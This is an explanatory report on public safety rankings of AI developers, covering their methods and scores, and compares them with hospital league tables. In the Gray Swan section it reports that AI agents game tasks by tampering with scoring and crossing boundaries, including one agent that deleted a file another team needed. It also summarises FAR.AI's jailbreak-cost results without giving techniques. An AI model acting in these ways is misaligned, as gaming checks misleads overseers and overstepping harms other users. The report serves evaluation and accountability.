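# What public rankings of AI developers' safety can and cannot reliably show

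## The public safety rankings of AI developers and how they are made

Several organisations publish safety grades or scores for the companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and Mistral of France. The scores cover whether a company looks for dangerous abilities in a model before releasing it, what it promises to do if it finds them, how much it tells outsiders, and how well its models resist attempts to misuse them. The oldest ranking, a transparency index from Stanford University, dates from October 2023. The newest, from the AI security company Gray Swan, appeared in December 2026.

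A rating is the score or grade that an organisation receives against a standard. A ranking, or league table, orders organisations by their scores. A company can rise in a ranking while its rating falls, if its rivals' ratings fall further. An indicator is one item on which an organisation is scored, such as whether it publishes a whistleblowing policy. Raters usually group indicators into domains, grade each domain, and then add the weighted grades into a single composite score for each company. Every composite score depends on a choice of weights, even a plain average, which gives every part equal weight.

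The best-studied precedents for ranking AI developers are league tables of hospitals and schools. Hospital tables rank hospitals, or sometimes surgeons, by results such as the share of patients who die after an operation, and school tables rank schools by their pupils' examination results. New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery in 1990, and the British government began publishing examination results for secondary schools in England in 1992. Such tables have since appeared year after year, some covering thousands of institutions, and they are based on outcomes that are easy to count. Researchers have therefore been able to study how long a high position lasts, how much it depends on the patients or pupils an institution receives, what staff do to improve their figures, and whether patients and parents pay attention to the tables. There is no comparable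 data on AI developers yet. The rankings cover only nine or twelve companies, which is too few for much statistical analysis, and most of the scores count policies and documents rather than outcomes.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the widest scope of the rankings. The Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. It published its first index in late 2024 and further editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. In late August 2026, its website still listed the July edition as the latest. If FLI keeps to its usual half-yearly schedule, the next edition will appear around December 2026.

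The Institute begins by choosing companies. It looks for developers whose models ranked among the most capable on the public leaderboard Arena on 11 April 2026, and for evidence that they are still investing in new models. It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is new in this edition. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the Institute kept it for one more round because of its continued research.

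The nine companies then face 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment has six indicators, including whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, gives outside experts access before release, and pays people who report vulnerabilities.
- Current Harms has nine. Four are results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The others cover matters such as users' privacy, watermarks on AI output, the company's record of safety incidents and its military work.
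- Safety Frameworks has four, which concern the quality of a company's safety framework, its published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models.
- Existential Safety has four, on plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance & Accountability also has four. One concerns the company's legal structure and three concern whistleblowing.
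- Information Sharing has ten, from publishing the standing instructions a company gives its models to its stance on AI legislation. One of the ten is whether the company answered the Institute's own survey.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collect the evidence. For the July 2026 edition, they gathered public material up to 3 June: the technical reports that accompany new models, research papers, company policies, interviews with executives, benchmark results and press investigations. On 20 April, they also sent every company a 35-question survey to fill gaps in the public record on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had replied for the December 2025 edition. The staff cannot check what companies report about themselves and take it as true.

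All of this goes into a set of grading sheets for each domain, which list the facts about each company under each indicator. The sheets also summarise the relevant Chinese rules, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and recent American state laws. They include the Chinese rules because companies in China tend to work under binding rules and government standards where American companies publish voluntary pledges, so a reviewer who looked only for pledges would find few from Chinese companies.

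Seven reviewers do the grading. They include computer scientists such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and specialists in governance such as Robert Trager of Oxford. Each reviewer gives every company a letter, from A+ to F, in the domains that match the reviewer's expertise, so some domains have fewer graders than others. The grading scales describe absolute standards of performance, which means that all nine companies could in principle earn an A, or an F. Within a domain the Institute fixes no weights. One reviewer may care most about outside testing and another about the range of risks a company tests for, and both give a single letter. The Institute then takes two averages:

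- domain score = the mean of the reviewers' grades in that domain
- overall score = the sum of the six domain scores, divided by six

The second step strongly affects the overall score because it gives each domain a sixth of the total. The four Existential Safety indicators together therefore count as much as the ten on Information Sharing. If reviewers gave equal weight to every indicator within a domain, each Existential Safety indicator would determine 1/24 of a company's overall score and each Information Sharing indicator 1/60.

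The Institute converts letter grades into numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and so on down to 0 for an F, with steps of 0.3 or 0.4 for pluses and minuses. It appears to award a letter only when a score has reached that letter's value. Anthropic's six domain grades in July 2026 average 2.55 when converted back into numbers, but its published overall score is 2.66 because the Institute averages the domain scores before rounding them down to letters. That score is 0.04 short of a B-. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the Institute's table lists it at C, although a sentence in the accompanying text still gives the C+ from the previous edition.

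The following table compares the results of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Winter edition from December 2025, with those of the Summer 2026 edition from July 2026.

| Company | Winter 2025 place | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 place | Summer 2026 score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2.67 (C+) | 1 | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2.31 (C+) | 2 | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
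| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2.08 (C) | 3 | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 6 | 1.10 (D) | 4 | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 1.12 (D) | 5 | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 8 | 0.98 (D-) | 6 | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 4 | 1.17 (D) | 7 | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 1.02 (D) | 8 | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | – | 9 | 0.33 (F) | – |

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta gained points. Alibaba Cloud rose two places even though its score fell. In its summary, the Institute singles out xAI for dropping from fourth place to seventh, but DeepSeek lost slightly more points and fell only one place because it started near the bottom. In December, the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of each other, so a small change in any one company's score could move it several places.

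The indicators and the review panel also changed between the two editions. For the summer edition, the Future of Life Institute added two indicators to Current Harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. Two of the eight winter reviewers left the panel and one new member joined. An overall score can also barely change while the grades for individual areas shift. Anthropic's overall score fell by a hundredth of a point between editions, but its Risk Assessment grade fell from B to C+ and its Information Sharing grade from A- to B+, while its grades for Current Harms, Existential Safety and Governance & Accountability all rose.

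The domain grades for Summer 2026 were as follows.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
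| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Three companies share the top letter grade in Risk Assessment, but the Institute names OpenAI as the leader based on decimal scores that it does not publish. Existential Safety is the weakest domain for almost all the companies. Six fail it, and the reviewers attribute the three passes to research output and support for outside researchers, having found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three. Four of the nine companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) have no published safety framework. Any credit they receive in that domain comes from signing general commitments and, for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, from having a dedicated safety team.

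The reviewers' comments help explain some of the grades. OpenAI has some of the best benchmark results in Current Harms, but reviewers also weighed lawsuits over users' suicides. In Governance & Accountability, they judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company. In its general findings, the panel most stressed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

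### Scores for commitments and disclosure

The Safety Frameworks domain takes its indicators, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. SaferAI's own ranking examines safety frameworks in much more depth. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies that had pledged to publish one at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. The twelve overlap only partly with FLI's nine. They include Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and smaller firms such as Cohere and Magic, but no Chinese company and not Mistral, which had made the pledge but had not published a framework.

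Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from risk management in older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. Within each dimension, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. One criterion is that a framework should state the most risk the company will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks or an amount of economic damage for cyber-attacks. A framework scores 0% on that criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 50% for a moderate one. The scale then rises through 75% and 90% to 100% for an exemplary treatment. Discretionary wording, such as saying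 the company "may consider" a measure, scores lower than a promise.

Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others then reviewed every score for consistency across companies. Each of the 780 scores is published with the passage it is based on, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. A company that disagrees can see exactly where it lost points, which it cannot do with FLI's confidential letter grades.

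The overall scores are low. Anthropic received 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 of the United Arab Emirates 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Anthropic's score is the average of 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysis, 41% for treatment and 49% for governance, and no company reached 50% in any dimension. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. They concede that the standard is aspirational, since AI risk management is young compared with risk management in the industries that supplied the criteria.

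These figures are out of date. The 34% is based on Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with a version that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised for softening the company's commitment to pause. According to the institute, SaferAI updated its ranking in July 2026.

Stanford's index counts what companies disclose and does not judge the quality of their safety policies. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) assessed thirteen developers on 100 indicators. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model.) The indicators follow the supply chain, from the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, through the model itself and its developer's tests, to its distribution, use and effects. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate disclosure.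 Each developer receives a total score out of 100. Many of the indicators are only loosely connected with safety, such as those on how a company acquired its training data and how much energy training consumed.

The Stanford team asks companies to write a transparency report about themselves. Seven of the thirteen did so for 2025. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched for the information, using AI agents to help find documents and a person to review each one. The team also talks with companies so that they can clarify a practice or disclose something new. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend a good deal on how much effort a company puts into the exercise.

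The average score in 2025 was about 41 out of 100. IBM led with 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba ranked between the top three and the bottom three, with an average of 36. The overall average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Part of the fall in 2025 may be due to changes in the indicators, which the team rewrote that year, adding new ones on how companies acquire data and how people use the models. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to disclose. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top three, no longer disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model.

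AI Lab Watch was for a time the most detailed one-person attempt to score companies on their efforts to avert catastrophe. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, ran it as a website where readers could open any cell of a scorecard to see the evidence behind it. Its scores were lower than FLI's grades might suggest. Stelling and colleagues cite 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta. When Stein-Perlman launched a rebuilt version in May 2025, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked why the numbers were then so prominent. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing, and that he knew of no way to play them down without losing what they conveyed. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would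 mean, and got no answer in the thread.

The site was last updated on 15 September 2025. The Future of Life Institute still uses the site's catalogue of companies' safety research as evidence in the Existential Safety domain, adding newer papers and companies that the site did not cover.

### Rankings that test the models

Two rankings from 2026 are based on direct tests of companies' models rather than on what the companies write. One is the AI Security Leaderboard, which the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched on 29 July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the ranking measures the strength of a model's safeguards, the technical barriers meant to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past these safeguards. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models under the same conditions and estimated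 how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field. That amount is the model's score, so a higher score means a better-defended model.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimates that finding one by its methods would cost more than $14,000. It jailbroke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300 each. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all the fields tested and $24 for cyber attacks alone. FAR.AI calls the results a floor. The tests covered only one selection of attacks, and a skilled attacker could probably do better than the estimates suggest. The dollar figures indicate how hard a jailbreak is to find with FAR.AI's tools and are not market prices.

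Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, is much broader, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Some benchmarks test for catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and others for everyday faults, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gray Swan writes the tests itself and keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, even by accident. It lists the results separately for each benchmark.

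The two weapons benchmarks measure the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical misuse, it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological misuse, it was 2.9% for Astra and 6.2% for Neon. Another benchmark measures the share of runs in which an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, cheats on ordinary work. Gray Swan has scores for 20 models, each averaged over 25 scenarios.

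According to a news report on the launch, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test's scenarios take place in 11 simulated working environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one reported case, an agent asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using.

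GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Another news item, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Other Google models did much better, with Gray Swan measuring 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Ranking companies by these figures would require choosing which model represents Google, and that choice could put Google close behind Anthropic or last.

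### What each ranking scores

The six rankings draw on four kinds of evidence. Disclosure is what a company makes public about its models and conduct. Commitments are what it promises to do. Practice is what it has done, as far as outsiders can tell. Tested behaviour is how its models respond in tests run by someone other than the developer.

| Ranking | Disclosure | Commitments | Practice | Tested model behaviour |
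|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index (FLI) | Yes, chiefly in Information Sharing | Yes, chiefly in Safety Frameworks | Yes, from public records and survey answers | In part: four benchmarks among the 37 indicators |
| SaferAI's framework scores | No | Yes, on 65 criteria | No | No |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index (Stanford) | Yes, on 100 indicators | No | No | No |
| AI Lab Watch (last updated September 2025) | In part | In part | Yes, from public records | No |
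| AI Security Leaderboard (FAR.AI) | No | No | No | Yes: the cost of defeating safeguards |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker (Gray Swan) | No | No | No | Yes, on 17 benchmarks |

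## What a safety score measures

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its publisher says it measures. Stanford's researchers claim only to measure transparency, so their index can be valid even if an accurate count of disclosures shows nothing about how dangerous a company's models are. The Future of Life Institute presents its index as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop and release advanced AI, so its grades are valid only if the companies with higher grades take more care.

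The most direct way to check validity is to see whether scores predict the results people care about, and researchers can do this for hospitals. *Composite Measures For Predicting Surgical Mortality In The Hospital* (Dimick, Staiger and colleagues, 2009) combined the number of operations performed at American hospitals with the number of patients who died. For all six types of surgery studied, the combined score strongly predicted how hospitals would perform later. AI safety rankings have no equivalent check, and most do not count results.

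### Structure, process and outcome

Research on hospital quality usually follows a three-part scheme that the physician Avedis Donabedian set out in his 1966 essay *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (reprinted as Donabedian, 2005). Each part has a rough counterpart in AI.

| | In a hospital | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Staff qualifications, equipment, administration | Legal structure, the board's powers, safety teams, protection for whistleblowers |
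| Process | Whether patients receive the right tests and treatment | Testing for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse, monitoring, security |
| Outcome | Recovery, disability, death | Harm that the company's models do |

Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of medical care but saw several problems with relying on them. Patients die for reasons that have nothing to do with their care, some results take decades to appear, and a high death rate does not reveal what a hospital is doing wrong. Assessing the process is less conclusive but addresses more directly whether doctors are practising good medicine. Information about structure is the easiest to collect, but researchers often do not know how far good facilities and sound administration lead to good care.

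In a later article, *The quality of care* (1988), Donabedian wrote that assessors need detailed information about the causal links between structure, process and outcome. For an AI company, even an excellent whistleblowing policy is evidence of safety only if such policies lead employees to report dangers, managers then act on the reports, and those actions prevent harm.

Most of the indicators in the AI rankings concern what Donabedian called structure and process, not outcomes. Only one of the nine indicators in the Future of Life Institute's Current Harms domain, the one on major safety incidents, measures harm, although the institute describes the domain as covering demonstrated outcomes. The four benchmarks measure how models respond to test questions, and watermarks and privacy protections are parts of the process. If the indicators within the domain have equal weight, the one on incidents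 determines 1/54 of a company's overall score.

### Hospital scores and death rates

Process scores would be good enough if they reliably predicted outcomes. *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (Werner and Bradlow, 2006) is the best-known test of this in hospitals. Medicare is the American public insurance scheme for older people, and Hospital Compare was the government website that published hospitals' scores. Werner and Bradlow compared the 2004 scores of 3,657 hospitals with the death rates of Medicare patients, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The scores covered ten process measures, such as whether heart attack patients received aspirin on arrival and how soon pneumonia patients received antibiotics.

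Hospitals with better scores had only slightly lower death rates. The researchers compared hospitals at the 75th percentile, which scored better than three quarters of the others, with hospitals at the 25th. For heart attacks, the better-scoring hospitals' death rate was 0.5 percentage points lower during the hospital stay, 0.6 points lower within 30 days and 1.2 points lower within a year. The differences were 0.1 to 0.2 points for heart failure and 0.1 to 0.5 for pneumonia. Even hospitals that did well on every heart attack measure had death rates only 0.8 to 1.8 points below those of hospitals that did badly on every one.

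A difference of 1.2 points means 12 fewer deaths among every 1,000 heart attack patients, which many patients would want to know about. But the scores leave out most of what makes death rates differ between hospitals. In *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction*, Bradley, Herrin and colleagues (2006) found that measures of heart attack care together explained 6% of the variation in 30-day death rates between 962 hospitals.

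A follow-up, *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care* (Werner, Bradlow and Asch, 2008), suggests that process scores deserve attention because they can indicate good care beyond the treatments they measure. The researchers used clinical studies of how many lives each treatment saves to calculate how large the gap in death rates between high- and low-scoring hospitals should be if the treatments alone were responsible. For most heart attack measures, the actual gap was three times as large, so hospitals that gave the measured treatments more reliably were apparently also doing other, unmeasured things well. Similarly, an AI company that writes a careful safety framework may be careful in general. But Werner and colleagues add that it is unclear whether a hospital that improves on the measured treatments will also improve in other ways.

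Later research in the Netherlands found even less of a connection. *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators* (Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues, 2021) used eight years of published data on breast cancer, bowel cancer and hip replacements from about 78 hospitals a year. It tested 204 pairings of a structure or process indicator with an outcome. Only 27 were statistically significant, 16 in the expected direction and 11 in the opposite one. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about ten. Hospitals that improved their process scores over the years did not consistently improve their outcomes either.

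Salampessy and colleagues do not conclude that the treatments are useless. A clinical trial changes one thing and holds the rest constant, whereas a hospital's results depend on many things at once. Bad outcomes can also lead to high process scores, because a hospital with many infections may respond by following the rules on antibiotics more strictly.

The evidence is mixed. Salampessy and colleagues cite an American study in which all three process measures tested were linked to death rates. A 2007 systematic review, *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, covered 36 studies, some of which reached opposite conclusions by the same method. *Hospital quality measures* (Ngantcha, Le-Pogam and colleagues, 2017) reports that, of the 51 relationships between care and mortality examined in the review, about half ran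 in the expected direction, 31% showed no association, and 18% ran in the opposite direction.

Ngantcha and colleagues also studied French hospitals, and their results are more relevant to AI because some of their indicators measured record-keeping. Hospitals with more complete medical records did not have significantly lower mortality. More complete anaesthetic records were associated with lower mortality at 30 days, but this was barely significant, and there was no significant association at 60 or 90 days. The indicator most consistently linked to mortality was whether staff recorded a patient's weight within two days of admission, which requires them to weigh the patient as well as keep a record.

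American hospitals have also been ranked on self-reported safety. The Leapfrog Group, a coalition of large companies that buy health care, asked hospitals to report their safety practices and published which quarter of the ranking each hospital fell into. *Higher hospital safety rating not associated with lower risk of in-hospital death* (Medical Xpress, 2009) reports that Leslie Kernisan and colleagues matched 155 of these hospitals with data on deaths. From the lowest-scoring quarter to the highest, the adjusted death rates were 1.97%, 2.04%, 1.96% and 2.00%. The researchers thought the self-reporting might be at fault rather than the practices. *Dissecting Leapfrog* (Smith, Reichert and Ameling, 2017) later found that most hospitals gave themselves nearly perfect scores, and that these scores heavily influenced the letter grades Leapfrog had by then begun to award.

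The size of these effects cannot be applied to AI companies, whose work and risks are too different, but the link between process and outcome still needs to be tested. AI raters have less evidence for that link than hospital raters had. Hospital Compare counted treatments that clinical research had already shown to save lives. SaferAI took its criteria from other industries, and when Stelling and colleagues suggest that better frameworks could make AI substantially safer, they explicitly assume that framework quality correlates with risk reduction.

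### What companies say, promise, do and achieve

A safety grade can reflect what a company says, what it promises, what it does or what it achieves. With outside testing, for example, a company may say that independent experts tested its latest model and promise that they will test the next one. It acts when it gives them access to the model, though perhaps for too short a time to find much. It achieves something if the experts find faults, the company repairs them, and the model becomes harder to misuse. A reader who sees only a B for testing cannot tell how much of the grade comes from each of the four.

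SaferAI scores what companies promise in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they can check whether a framework contains a commitment, but not whether the commitment is any good. A company can earn credit for setting a threshold at which it will add safeguards, even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would not reach it. It can also earn credit for promising an outside audit, then choose an auditor who lacks expertise or independence.

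Stelling and colleagues also score companies' promises without checking whether the companies kept them. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing the results of its evaluations, yet xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. A draft of the framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber attacks. The final version, published in August 2025, no longer contained those thresholds. The missing model card did not lower xAI's score, because SaferAI rated only the text of the framework.

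SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the scope partly because some companies publish far more than others, and partly because a research paper may describe something a company did once and then abandoned. The narrower method makes the comparison more consistent but excludes most of the evidence about what companies do in practice.

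The Future of Life Institute looks for evidence of what companies do in practice, but it relies mainly on what they choose to publish. It has to take their reports on trust, and it acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor safety from poor transparency. It also cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This protection is among the most important a company can have, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's monitoring and could try to remove its safeguards. Companies rarely disclose how they guard their weights, so the Institute looks instead at a different issue, how they test their models for cyber risks.

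Where outsiders can compare a company's policy with its conduct, the two often differ. The Institute grades whistleblowing policies separately from how companies have treated people who speak up. Its reviewers found that the companies' treatment of these people did not match their policies at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. At Google DeepMind, they pointed to complaints of retaliation and to employees' dissent over military contracts.

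Asking companies directly does not settle the matter. Donabedian describes the same difficulty in early studies of doctors, in which assessors interviewed the doctors to fill gaps in patients' records. One experienced assessor complained of having to either accept the doctors' statements that their care had been excellent or conclude that the statements were untrue. Raters who survey AI companies have the same choice unless somebody can inspect the companies.

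### Outcomes that raters can observe

No one can check the scores against outcomes for catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the loss of control over an AI system. None of the ranked companies, from Anthropic in first place to Mistral in last, has caused such a catastrophe, so they all have the same record on these risks.

The clean records are also weak evidence that the companies are safe. A company with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have a 97% chance of avoiding one for three years. A company ten times as dangerous would still have a 73% chance. Hospitals record enough deaths each year for differences this large to show. Aviation and nuclear power became safer gradually by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues warn that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, leaving no opportunity to do the same.

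Lesser outcomes, such as safety incidents, can serve as a partial check. They are the closest equivalent to a hospital's death rate, and they have already lowered some companies' grades. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers failed xAI on Current Harms after reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. They marked Meta down partly for its record on children's safety, which had led to a $375 million jury finding. But many of the incidents at other companies are allegations in undecided lawsuits. Companies with more users tend to have more incidents, and those that look harder for problems report more of them, which is known as surveillance bias. Incidents are also most informative about the kinds of harm that have already happened. A company's failure to protect a distressed teenager is serious, but is only indirect evidence of how well the company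 would stop someone from designing a pathogen.

Tests of resistance to misuse come closer to measuring catastrophic risk. A person who wants a public model's help with a biological weapon must first get past its safeguards, and FAR.AI measures how much that costs. Its results also provide a rough check on the Institute's grades. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the models it tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, which ranked first and second in the Institute's index that month. It cheaply broke the models from Google DeepMind and xAI, which ranked third and seventh. A valid score would produce this pattern, but with only four companies, two unrelated rankings would agree on the top two one time in six.

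Even perfect resistance to jailbreaks would not protect against a thief who has stolen the model's weights, or against a model that pursues aims of its own. Tests of released models also come too late to cover the period when a company is using a new model internally before release. According to the Future of Life Institute, only OpenAI has disclosed how its outside testing relates to internal use, and OpenAI reported that the testing finished only after a period of broad use within the company.

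Raters could also count the commitments that companies keep. They could do this without waiting for an accident or getting access to a company's models, just as anyone could see that Grok 4 had no model card. But many commitments are too vague to break. No decision a company makes can violate a framework clause under which it "may consider" pausing development. A company can also keep a good record by promising little, or by rewriting a promise before breaking it. California now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A good record would show that a company's word is reliable, but not whether its promises were strong enough.

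### When documents and protection diverge

Suppose company A has strong safeguards and good security but publishes almost nothing about them. Company B publishes a detailed framework, long model cards and an exemplary whistleblowing policy, but its safeguards are easy to defeat and its staff ignore the framework. A is the safer company. The rankings would probably order them as follows.

| Ranking | Higher place | Reason |
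|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's framework scores | B | Only the written framework counts |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | B | Only disclosure counts |
| AI Safety Index | Probably B | Most domains depend on published evidence |
| AI Lab Watch | Probably B | The evidence comes from public records |
| AI Security Leaderboard | A | A's safeguards cost more to defeat |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | A, on the misuse benchmarks | A's models resist more attempts |

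In the AI Safety Index, which of the two companies scores higher depends on how far apart their grades are. Suppose A receives an A (4.0) for Current Harms and a D (1.0) in each of the other five domains, while B receives an F (0) for Current Harms and a B (3.0) in the rest. A's overall score is then (4 + 5 × 1) ÷ 6 = 1.5, and B's is (0 + 5 × 3) ÷ 6 = 2.5, a full letter grade higher. With these Current Harms grades, B scores higher overall whenever its average in the other five domains is more than 0.8 points above A's. Reviewers who knew that B's staff ignored the framework would presumably mark B down, but they might have no way of finding out.

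The July 2026 results contain a milder version of this case. Alibaba Cloud has no published safety framework, but its models did better on the benchmarks than reviewers expected, and it received a C- for Current Harms. Meta has a framework and received a D- in that domain, yet it ranks two places higher overall. This shows that a company can do better in the domain closest to outcomes and still rank lower. It does not prove that Alibaba Cloud is the safer company, since Meta's grade also reflects harm to children on very widely used services.

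Stelling and colleagues chose practices they believe companies should document publicly, so a company with a thin framework has failed at something that matters even if its private practices are good. Outsiders cannot hold it to rules they have never seen, and regulators cannot tell whether it has quietly relaxed them. Donabedian similarly considered good record-keeping a legitimate part of good medical practice, as well as the source of information about the rest of that practice.

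Some evidence supports this view. Donabedian describes a study by Rosenfeld that separated faults that might only be poor recording from faults in the care itself, and found that hospitals tended to do well or badly on both. But Donabedian also cites Clute's finding that family doctors with inadequate records could still provide good or even excellent care, and the French results on medical records are consistent with this. Medical records are also an imperfect comparison for public documents, because a patient's record helps the next doctor treat the patient. The equivalent in an AI company is its internal engineering and test records, which could be excellent without anyone outside ever seeing them.

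The reply therefore justifies giving A a low mark for accountability, but not giving B a high mark for safety, because B's documents do not make its models harder to misuse. It also doesn't settle how to grade a company about which little is known. When the Future of Life Institute's reviewers assessed whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found too little evidence to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation.

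## Comparing like with like

Even a valid score can be unfair when organisations work under different conditions. A hospital that takes the sickest patients will have a higher death rate than one that treats mild cases, and a school that selects the ablest children will get better exam results than its neighbours even if its teaching is no better. Statisticians have developed ways to adjust for such differences in hospitals and schools, but nobody has done so for AI companies, and it is much less clear what a rater should adjust for.

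### Adjusting for patients and pupils

Case-mix adjustment corrects results for differences in what organisations have to deal with. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, describe how New York does this in its public reports on heart bypass surgery. The state pools the records of all bypass patients and fits a statistical model that estimates each patient's chance of dying from their condition before the operation, ignoring who operated. The sum of these chances across a hospital's patients is the number of deaths to expect if the hospital does as well as the state as a whole. The state then calculates:

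- adjusted death rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state average death rate

Suppose the state average is 3%, and the model gives high-risk patients a 6% chance of dying and low-risk patients a 1% chance. Two hospitals, Northside and Southside, each operate on 500 people.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 400 | 100 |
| Low-risk patients | 100 | 400 |
| Expected deaths | 24 + 1 = 25 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
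| Observed deaths | 20 | 12 |
| Unadjusted death rate | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Adjusted death rate | 20 ÷ 25 × 3% = 2.4% | 12 ÷ 10 × 3% = 3.6% |

Northside has the higher death rate but the better result, because it lost fewer patients than the model predicted and Southside lost more.

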